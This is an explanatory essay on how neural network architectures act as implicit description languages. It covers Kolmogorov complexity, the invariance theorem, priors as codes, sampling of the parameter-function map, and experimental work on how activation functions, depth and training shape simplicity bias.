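# Neural network architectures as implicit description languages: which functions each finds simple

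## Description languages, code length and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. It does not change the architecture, which consists of the number of units, which units feed into which, and the arithmetic each one performs. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the examples equally well, and these settings can give different outputs for every input outside the examples. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit the training data.

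One way to study that bias is to treat the architecture as a language. Some functions are easy to express in a given architecture, meaning that a large share of the possible weight settings produce them, while others require a rare combination of weights. Human languages also make some ideas easier to express than others. Swedish has a single word, *morbror*, for a mother's brother, while English uses a phrase. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description, makes this comparison exact.

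### Codes and shortest programs

A description language assigns each function or object one or more bit strings, called codes. The complexity of an object in that language is the length of its shortest code. There are only two one-bit strings and four two-bit strings, so no language can give every object a short code. Kraft's inequality makes this limit exact for prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. If the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum 2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … is at most 1. A one-bit codeword contributes 1/2 to this sum and a two-bit codeword contributes 1/4. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, also proves the converse, that for any list of lengths satisfying the inequality, some prefix code has exactly those lengths.

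Kolmogorov complexity uses computer programs as the codes. For a universal computer U, one that can imitate any other computer, K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. The first ten billion digits of π have frequencies that look random, so a code based on frequencies alone would need more than 30 billion bits, but a program of a few lines prints them all. Such strings are unusual. There are so few short programs that fewer than a quarter of the strings of any given length have a program more than two bits shorter than themselves. No algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x, so experiments use computable substitutes.

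### The invariance theorem and its constant

The definition mentions a particular computer, and a different one would give different numbers. The invariance theorem limits how different. For any two universal computers U and V there is a number c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U's language. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program that prints x on V gives a program for U that prints x. Its length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. Swapping the two computers gives the other half of the inequality. The translation constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, and it does not depend on x because the same two interpreters work for every x.

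The theorem needs a small condition on the computers, which must accept an interpreter followed by an ordinary program at its ordinary length. It fails for Bédard's universal machine, which takes the simulated program only in unary, with the number n written as n ones.

The constant c can be small in practice. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) defines two tiny universal languages, one based on the lambda calculus and one on combinatory logic, and measures interpreters for them. An interpreter for combinatory logic written in the lambda calculus takes 124 bits, so any description in combinatory logic can be carried over to the lambda calculus by adding about that many bits. The lambda calculus needs 210 bits to interpret itself. Less tidy systems need more. Tromp puts the universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose wrote out in a book at 5,495 bits. An interpreter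 for the same lambda calculus written in C takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, according to IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), Tromp's entry in a contest for obscure C programs. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, in a passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

A few hundred bits are negligible for a file of a million bits, but not for a small function. A function that takes seven bits and returns one has only 128 possible inputs, so a list of its outputs fits into 128 bits. A translation constant of 200 bits is larger than that list, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how differently two languages can rank such functions. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) makes the same point about short strings in general.

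The mathematics also sets no limit on how large c can be. Gács (2021) points out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that for every string, some optimal language gives that string complexity zero. Adding a rule to any universal language so that the empty program prints the chosen string gives such a language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar language, in which a very short program stands for a long one.

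Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the complexities per symbol under two fixed languages converge as the sequence gets longer. But if someone fixes the sequence first and chooses the languages afterwards, the gap can be any size. Comparisons between neural networks look more like the second case, since the task is given and the architecture varies.

### Every prior is a language

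A description language is another way of writing a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers before any data come in. Bédard gives the example of a race in which eight horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. The best prefix code for reporting a long run of winners gives the favourite a one-bit codeword, the next three horses two, three and four bits, and each outsider six. This code averages two bits per race, compared with three for a code that gives all eight horses codewords of equal length. Each codeword's length in the best code is −log₂ P, where P is the horse's probability of winning.

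This works for any prior. Probabilities add up to 1, so the lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole bits, satisfy Kraft's inequality, and a prefix code with those lengths exists. Conversely, a prefix code whose shortest codeword for x has length l defines a prior with weight 2^(−l) on x, after rescaling if the weights add up to less than 1. Sterkenburg concludes that "simple" is relative to a code just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. The claim that a learner has a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions of low complexity, therefore has no definite meaning until the measure of complexity is specified.

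Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, is the prior that corresponds to Kolmogorov complexity. The prior P_U(x) is the probability that a universal computer U prints x when coin flips supply its program. It equals the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the length of p. The programs must form a prefix code, or the sum can diverge. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K_U(x)), and the coding theorem shows that all the others together raise the total by at most a constant factor. If changing the computer changes K_U(x) by up to c bits, it can change the prior by a factor of up to about 2^c, which is around 10^60 when c is 200. People dispute whether any one universal prior should be the standard for learning.

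A network with random weights also defines a prior over functions. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Drawing the weights at random from a fixed distribution therefore gives each function f a probability P(f), and −log₂ P(f) is the code length of f in the language of that architecture. A function that turns up once in a thousand draws has a code length of about 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20.

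The smallest example is a single unit with one input x, which is 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. There are four functions from one bit to one bit. "Always 0" and "always 1" each have probability 3/8, while "copy the input" and "reverse the input" each have probability 1/8. The constant functions therefore have code lengths of about 1.4 bits, and the other two have code lengths of 3 bits. Without b, the unit can only output 0 at x = 0. "Always 0" and "copy the input" then have probability 1/2 and a code length of 1 bit each, and the other two functions have no code because the unit cannot compute them.

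No translation constant links these two languages. The invariance theorem assumes that each language can express an interpreter for the other, and a unit this small cannot. That assumption may also fail for any network of fixed size, so the theorem alone does not show that two architectures must roughly agree on which functions are simple.

Training also differs from drawing weights at random. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, and it may reach some functions that fit the data more readily than others with the same prior probability. The random-weight language accounts for part of a network's inductive bias, and experiments have to determine how large that part is.

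### The same data, two predictions

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on the choice of language. The example uses the integers modulo 19, which run from 0 to 18 and then start again, so 18 + 1 = 0. An unknown function f maps each of these numbers to a number in the same set. The task is to predict f(0) given that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11.

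The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the cubic

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19)

fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three data points. It gives f(0) = 9. In fact 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). A learner whose prior treats all functions alike learns nothing about f(0) from the three examples. Its language gives every function a code of the same length, about 81 bits.

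The usual defence of f(x) = x is that it belongs to a small family, so a good fit is less likely to be luck. There are only 361 functions of the form ax + b, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that another family, x³ − 4x² + ax + b, also has 361 members and contains the cubic. If the true function is the cubic, this family does much better than ax + b.

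The same swap works with code lengths. One language describes a polynomial by listing its coefficients. Each coefficient takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, so f(x) = x takes 8.5 bits and the cubic takes 17 (ignoring the bit or two needed to give the number of coefficients). The difference gives odds of 361 to 1 for the prediction 0 over the prediction 9. A second language has x³ − 4x² built in as its default opening and spells out other polynomials in full. In this language the cubic takes 8.5 bits and f(x) = x takes 17, so the odds are reversed.

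The second language seems like cheating because someone designed it with the answer in mind. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that it feels that way, but that feeling is itself a preference among languages, and it did not come from the data. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't work as a general rule either, because it does very badly on the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which most people would call simple. Past experience can't justify a choice of language from scratch, because a record of which functions came up before is another set of examples to extrapolate from. Ebtekar and colleagues instead measure code length relative to the information a learner already has. Relative to what we already know, a method that settles on f(x) = x after the first example is easy to write down, but one that settles on the cubic before seeing all three examples would need about as much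 information as the examples contain.

### Four architectures

A **fully connected network** arranges its units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function, which is a fixed function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The design doesn't specify which inputs are neighbours. If the first layer's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling a function's input positions doesn't change its code length.

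In a **convolutional network**, long the standard design for images, each unit receives input from a small patch of neighbouring pixels, such as three by three. The units in a layer apply the same set of weights, called a filter, to their different patches. A three-by-three filter for a black-and-white image has nine weights, while a fully connected layer that turns a 28-by-28 image into a grid of the same size has more than 600,000. Because the weights are shared, a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere else without additional weights.

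A **recurrent network** processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a state, a list of numbers, and updates it at every step with the same weights. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information over many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell with gates. The gates are multipliers between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that control how much old content stays in the cell, how much new content enters, and how much of the cell's content reaches the output.

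The **transformer**, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every position, called a query, a key and a value. An operation called attention then passes values between positions, and a position receives more of another's value the better its query matches the other's key. A small fully connected network, identical at every position, then transforms the result. Basic attention ignores order, so designers usually add a signal for position. A transformer uses the same number of layers for any sequence length, whereas a recurrent network takes more sequential steps for longer sequences.

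### Boolean functions as a test bed

Researchers often compare these languages on Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return one bit. With n = 3 there are eight inputs and 2^8 = 256 functions, few enough to list. Parity returns 1 when the number of ones is odd, so for three bits it returns 1 on 001, 010, 100 and 111. Majority returns 1 when at least half of the bits are ones, so it returns 1 on 011, 101, 110 and 111.

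Sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that flip a function's output, averaged over all inputs. Three-bit parity has the maximum sensitivity, 3, because changing any bit switches the number of 1s between odd and even. For three-bit majority, no single change matters at 000 or 111, and two of the three possible changes matter at each of the other six inputs, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. A constant function has sensitivity 0, and "copy the first bit" has sensitivity 1. The gap between parity and majority widens with input length. On 101 bits, parity has sensitivity 101 and majority about 8.

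Parity and majority both have very short programs (count the ones, then check the count), so they have similar Kolmogorov complexity, but they differ greatly in sensitivity. A learner biased towards short programs should find both easy, while one biased towards low sensitivity should struggle with parity. Comparing how well an architecture learns the two functions therefore helps show which description language it resembles.

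### Shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. The reasoning is that most details of a physical system have no effect far away from it, so a short summary (such as the temperature of a gas rather than the position of every molecule) contains nearly all the information any learner could use.

Language dependence matters to this hypothesis because the two learners in the modulo-19 example saw identical data and still learned different rules. A fourth example at almost any other number would have ruled out one of them. The hypothesis could therefore be right about networks either because there is enough evidence to override the differences between their languages or because the languages are similar to begin with.

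## What random networks compute: sampling the parameter-function map

For a unit with one input, simple geometry gives the probability of each of the four functions. Nobody can do that calculation for a network with thousands of weights, so researchers estimate the probabilities by sampling. They draw all the weights at random, run the network on every possible input, and record the outputs as a string of bits, then repeat this with new weights. The share of draws that produce a given string is an estimate of P(f) for the function f with those outputs.

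Most of this work uses Boolean functions of seven bits. Each function is a string of 128 outputs, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A hundred million draws can only pick up functions with a probability of around one in a hundred million or more, or code lengths below about 27 bits. Some simple functions come up repeatedly in these draws. If every function were equally likely, each would have a code length of 128 bits, and the same function would almost certainly never come up twice.

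### Why frequent outputs have short descriptions

The coding theorem gives one reason to expect this. When a universal computer runs on random bits, the probability of an output x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. A network of fixed size is not a universal computer, but *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version of the theorem for any computable map with a finite set of inputs.

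The derivation is short. Given the map, a program can run through every input and tally how often each output appears. The tally gives the probability P(x) of each output, and a prefix code can then give x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits. The tallying program and the codeword together describe x. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant. Turning this around gives an upper limit on P(x). With a computable estimate in place of true Kolmogorov complexity, the working version is

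P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. On a plot of log P against complexity, the limit is a straight line sloping downwards. The slope a is roughly the log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the highest complexity among them, and it usually comes out within a factor of ten of 1.

The map has to meet five conditions. It must have a short description, be nonlinear and have many outputs. It must also have many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have far more inputs than others. Finally, it must not produce many strings like the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex to any compression method. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models of RNA folding, circadian rhythms, plant growth and financial trading.

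They also built a map that breaks the first condition. They filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied 32-bit inputs by it, and turned each of the 32 results into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The 1,024 random entries are part of the map and determine which outputs are common. When they instead made the grid by shifting one simple row a step at a time, simplicity bias appeared.

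That grid looks like a layer of a neural network, but in the parameter-function map the weights are the input. The map itself is only the architecture and the rule for running it, which a short program can specify.

The usual estimate of complexity in these experiments is a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity. It cuts the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. It then does the same from right to left, averages the two counts, and multiplies the average by the log₂ of the string's length. For a string of 128 bits, each piece therefore adds 7 bits, and constant strings are assigned a value of 7.

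### The first samples

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this idea to neural networks. They sampled the parameters of a fully connected network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Every function that came up frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

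The function at rank r, counting from the most common, had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128). This formula, which has no adjustable parameters, puts the most common function at about 1 draw in 89 and the second at about 1 in 177. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the largest sample had 10^10 draws, so most of that range is extrapolation.

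The bound can't explain why networks are biased, because a map that made all outputs equally likely would also satisfy it. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that there is a bias in the simplest case, a perceptron (a single unit) with n Boolean inputs and no added constant. Let T be the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, T is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

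The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose there are two inputs and the first weight is larger in size. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 on 01, 10 and 11, so T = 3. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 on 10 and 11, so T = 2. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 only on 01, so T = 1. If both are negative, T = 0. The four combinations of signs are equally likely and give four different values of T. The same holds for any number of inputs.

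With seven inputs, "always 0" is the only function with T = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have T = 1, and they share a probability of 1/128. A count near 64 also has a probability of 1/128, but far more functions share it, so each function is much rarer. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1. They also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers makes the bias stronger.

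A function that outputs 1 on very few inputs is simple, because a short list of those inputs describes it. Parity is also simple, because a short program computes it, but it outputs 1 on half of its inputs. It therefore has the maximum entropy, and a bias towards low entropy disfavours it.

### Weakening the bias

These studies couldn't test whether weakening a network's simplicity bias makes it learn worse, because ReLU networks have about the same bias however widely their weights are spread. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ran this test by changing the spread of the weights in networks that use tanh, an activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

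In a deep tanh network with small weights, similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. This is called the ordered regime. With large weights, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs, which is called the chaotic regime. An infinitely deep network changes from ordered to chaotic at σ_w = 1, where σ_w measures the spread of the weights. When a referee asked where this happened in the experiments, the researchers replied in the published *Peer Review File* that a ten-layer network changes gradually, with the first appreciable effect at about σ_w = 1.5. They also added samples with σ_w below 1, which looked much like those at 1.

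The main network had ten layers of 40 units and computed functions of seven bits. The researchers took 10^8 samples and varied σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the distribution resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias toward simple functions was weaker, but the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. For comparison, an unbiased learner picked at random from the about 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training examples, and did no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made significantly fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. Across 1,000 random starting points, the network with σ_w = 1 most often settled on a function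 simpler than the target, while the other typically settled on a more complex one. Averaged over every possible target, all three learners would do equally badly, so the advantage of a simplicity bias depends on the targets being simple.

Even a preference of 10^25 to 1 for a simple function over a complex one doesn't make random draws mostly simple, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose there are exactly 2^K functions at each complexity from 0 to 127, which makes almost exactly 2^128 in total. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), a random draw is equally likely to land on any complexity level. The 1,024 functions at K = 10 have the same combined probability as the million or so at K = 20, or the 2^127 at K = 127.

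Halving the exponent makes each function's probability proportional to 2^(−K/2). A function at K = 10 is still about 4 × 10^17 times as likely as one at K = 127. But all the functions up to K = 20 together now have less than one part in 10^16 of the total probability, and nearly every draw gives a function close to the maximum complexity.

Training data doesn't make up for the weaker prior. Suppose the target has K = 20, there are 64 training examples, and any unrelated function matches each example with probability 1/2. Under the first prior, the functions that fit by luck have a combined weight of 2^(−64) at each level, or 2^(−57) over all 128 levels, far below the target's 2^(−20). Under the second prior, about 2^63 functions at K = 127 fit by luck, and their combined weight is about 0.7, compared with about 0.001 for the target.

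The samples fit this explanation. With σ_w = 1, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly flat, and with σ_w = 8 almost all of it was on complex functions. In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this cap above the complexity of the target, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, but the error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed because its prior already limited the influence of complex functions.

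They saw a similar pattern in fully connected networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Raising σ_w or adding layers made the networks generalise worse. When the researchers replaced some correct MNIST labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. These systems were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is that the results resemble those from the small case.

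### Whether training follows the sampled prior

The sampled prior predicts what trained networks do only if training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which works on a few examples at a time. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images a million times, each from different random initial weights. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, for which there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers.

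For comparison, they estimated the probability that a network with random weights would give each set of answers, given that it fitted the training data. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the approximation, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximation.

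Convolutional networks, an LSTM trained on film reviews, and several variants of SGD gave similar results, but the details of training still mattered. With one variant, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. SGD and random sampling also matched much less closely when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under SGD, so SGD found many functions that random sampling almost never produced.

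The 2025 study made a similar comparison for seven-bit functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. The researchers averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the sampled prior for that level. The product predicted quite well the complexity of the functions SGD found, for three targets and several training set sizes. The researchers added statistical tests of the match after a referee asked twice for one.

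The main challenge comes from experiments with very little data. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights for a small convolutional network and kept only those that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, while networks trained by SGD reached 96.3%. Chiang and colleagues had reported earlier that the two methods perform about equally well, but they started SGD from unusually large weights. With such weights, the training loss was already so low when the network first fitted the examples that learning nearly stopped. When Peleg and Hein repeated that set-up, SGD reached only 83.6%. Making the network wider helped SGD and left the accuracy of the random networks mostly unchanged, while making it deeper hurt both.

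The amount of data may explain the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko compared the two methods on 30, 300 and 600 training images. Random guessing would almost never find weights that fit that many images, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. The walk can therefore reach extremely rare regions and estimate their size. Across three convolutional designs and two image datasets, SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Their networks had weights of only 1 and −1, which is a big simplification, but the trend agrees with the 2020 study, where SGD and random sampling matched much more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The random-weight prior seems to be a good first guide to trained networks when data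 are plentiful and clean, but a poor one with only a few dozen examples.

### Toy networks and infinite ones

The referees of the 2025 paper disagreed sharply about how much a seven-bit system can show. Referee 2 called the set-up extremely unrealistic and wanted the title to limit the claim to networks of that size. The researchers compared the set-up to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. Their network could express all 2^128 functions and could easily overfit, so it still raised the question of why networks usually don't. Referee 2 was not persuaded, and the researchers added a test with 128 input bits. In that test, an ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and a network with slightly larger σ_w didn't generalise at all.

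The added test addresses the complaint about size but not one about design, because the network was again fully connected and the samples provide no evidence about attention.

Referee 4 instead questioned whether there was anything left to explain. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, and existing theory can already predict how well those generalise. The researchers replied that the theory gives the error for a particular network and task, but doesn't explain why networks suit so many tasks. They proposed that this is because the prior cancels the growth in the number of functions. Referee 4 accepted this and, like Referee 3, recommended publication.

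### Simple functions can still be rare

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it sets no minimum for a simple one. On a universal computer, by contrast, any output with a 20-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−20). Dingle and colleagues found that many outputs of ordinary maps fall well below the bound. A later paper, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), links these outputs to unusually simple inputs. Most strings are complex, so simple inputs are scarce, and the outputs far below the bound can't have much probability in total. A particular simple function can still be one of them, and so be much less probable than the bound allows.

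A network can satisfy the bound even if it can express very few functions. When Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons in 2019, the probabilities stayed under a line of the predicted kind. But a perceptron can't compute parity, so parity has probability zero, which satisfies any upper bound. Even a network that could express only linear functions might satisfy the bound. The flat distribution at σ_w = 1 is stronger evidence because it shows that simple functions as a group receive a large share of the probability, although it doesn't show that each simple function does.

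The theory is also proved only for high complexities, where the unknown constants become negligible. They may not be negligible at 128 bits, so the good fit to small networks is an experimental finding. The 2019 paper adds that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also fell as its shortest Boolean formula got longer and as two measures related to sensitivity increased. All these measures correlate with one another, so the fall in probability with any one of them is weak evidence that this measure, rather than another, describes the network's language.

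Lempel-Ziv complexity is itself a description language, and it depends on the order in which the 128 outputs are listed, normally with the inputs counted upwards from 0000000 to 1111111. In that order, "copy the first bit" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which splits into three pieces and has a complexity of 21. "Copy the second bit" alternates blocks of 32, which splits into four pieces and has a complexity of 28. With a slope of 1, the bound allows the first function to be 128 times as probable as the second. In a fully connected network with independently drawn weights, the two functions have exactly the same probability, because swapping input bits doesn't change the distribution over functions.

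## How activation functions and layers set the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues changed the parts of a network one at a time to test whether the bias towards simple functions is inherent to neural networks. They conclude that it isn't. Each design had a preferred complexity, which could be low or high depending on its parts, and nearly all random networks of that design fell close to it.

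The networks took two inputs between −1 and 1 and returned one number. The researchers drew the weights at random, computed the output at every point of a 64-by-64 grid, and treated the results as a greyscale image. A simple function gives smooth shading, and a very complex one gives an image that looks like static.

They scored each image in three ways. The first score is the average frequency of the waves that add up to the image, with each wave weighted by its strength. An image made of a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of strength 1 at frequency 9 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3. The second score uses polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. For the third, they rounded the outputs to ten levels and counted the entries in the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor built from them. Reading the grid in a spiral or a zigzag made very little difference.

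The three complexity scores were correlated across random networks. The scores can disagree, since a fine checkerboard has a high frequency but compresses very well. Because they were correlated here, as the measures were in the seven-bit samples, we can't tell which score is closest to a network's implicit description language.

### What each component does

Random ReLU networks almost all had low complexity, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. A ReLU unit's output grows in proportion to any positive input, so larger weights stretch the range of the outputs but leave the pattern in the image much the same. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers, gave similar results, although complexity rose slightly with depth and weight size.

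The complexity of networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped (Gaussian) activation functions rose sharply with depth and weight size. A tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1, so larger weights make its slope steeper until it acts as a switch, and later layers combine these switches into finer patterns. With a sine unit, ten times the weight gives ten times as many oscillations. The tests used weights far beyond the usual starting range, up to 50 times that range for tanh, but Teney and colleagues argue that large signals inside trained networks would have the same effect as large weights.

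*Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how depth affects infinitely wide networks. In a random layer, the similarity of two outputs is a function κ(u) of the similarity u of the two inputs, and stacking L layers applies κ L times. Identical inputs give identical outputs, so κ(1) = 1. As depth grows, the network's output becomes constant if the slope of κ at that point is below 1 (the ordered regime) and varies on an ever finer scale if the slope is above 1 (the chaotic regime). The slope is exactly 1 for ReLU and about 1.18 for tanh. These figures assume weights that keep the signal equally strong from layer to layer. For tanh this means a σ_w of about 1.6, so the effect of depth doesn't require enormous weights.

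In their simulations with tanh, half of the variation lay at frequencies up to 3 with 20 layers, 15 with 40, 77 with 60 and 399 with 80. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) later proved that the expected size of the boundary where the output takes a given value grows in proportion to the slope raised to the power L/2, where L is the number of layers. For tanh, this is a factor of about five for every 20 layers, which matches the simulations. For ReLU, the expected size is the same at any depth.

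Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. When it comes before the activation function, it cancels any overall change in the size of the weights, which stops large weights from raising complexity. The usual version then multiplies the result by a learned number, which controls complexity when the activation function is sensitive to scale.

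Stacking activation functions makes deep networks complex. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets the signal bypass the activation functions. Residual connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function, at any depth.

Gating multiplies the outputs of two sets of units, as the gates in an LSTM do. Multiplying waves creates higher frequencies: waves of frequencies 3 and 5 multiply to give waves of frequencies 2 and 8. Gating raised complexity even in ReLU networks, and the increase was larger with greater depth and larger weights. *GmNet* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why gated image networks learn fine texture better than ungated ones.

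Width made no difference, because the random contributions of the units in a layer average out to the same result however many there are. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width left the accuracy of random networks mostly unchanged. Width can matter in other networks, though. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a much simplified network that multiplies several matrices to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. Here the simple answers are low-rank matrices, whose entries can all be computed from relatively few numbers. They proved that random weights that fit the measurements end up doing no better than chance as width grows, but approach perfect accuracy as depth grows. The proof for depth covers only networks without activation functions.

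Teney and colleagues say that networks have no inherent simplicity bias, while Mingard and colleagues call the bias inbuilt. Teney's group measured the complexity of the typical random function, whereas Mingard's estimated the probability of individual functions, so both can be right about the same network, as the tanh samples with σ_w = 8 showed.

### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network with a uniform prior over frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only the strength and phase of each wave. With random weights, every frequency is equally strong on average, and the output looks like static.

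They trained this network on 40% of the pixels in a 64-by-64 photograph and used it to fill in the others. It reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. ReLU networks filled the gaps with smooth shading and lost some of the fine detail. The unbiased network could express the whole photograph, but like the unbiased learner on seven-bit functions, it did not favor any one of the images that fitted the training pixels.

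The researchers also used it to repeat Chiang and colleagues' test of random weights that fit the training data. Such weights generalised in an ordinary network but not in the unbiased one.

### From random weights to trained networks

The complexity of random networks also roughly predicted what gradient descent would learn. In one task, the inputs were lists of integers from 0 to 15, and the network had to report whether their sum modulo M was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer flips more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10 but not for 7 or 4, even though it could fit the training examples perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied each unit's input by a suitable constant. For Gaussian units, the best constant was larger for the harder versions.

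In a second task, each training image showed a digit beside a band whose brightness also indicated the answer. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the band. Accuracy on the digit peaked at a medium preferred complexity and fell at higher levels.

The researchers then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks became simple again, while tanh, sine and Gaussian networks kept part of the complexity they had gained. So a ReLU network can learn a complex function, but only through a precise arrangement of its weights. Trained ReLU networks also filled in the photograph differently depending on the size of their starting weights, even though weight size had made no difference in random ones. *Neural Redshift* attributes this to the difficulty of reaching complex solutions from large starting weights.

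The transformer experiments used untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each copy started from one random token (a word or part of a word) and repeatedly added the token it rated most likely, up to 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them more compressible, and tanh or sine made them less so. These differences grew with depth. Attention raises a transformer's complexity by multiplying signals together, while GELU, layer normalisation and residual connections keep it down.

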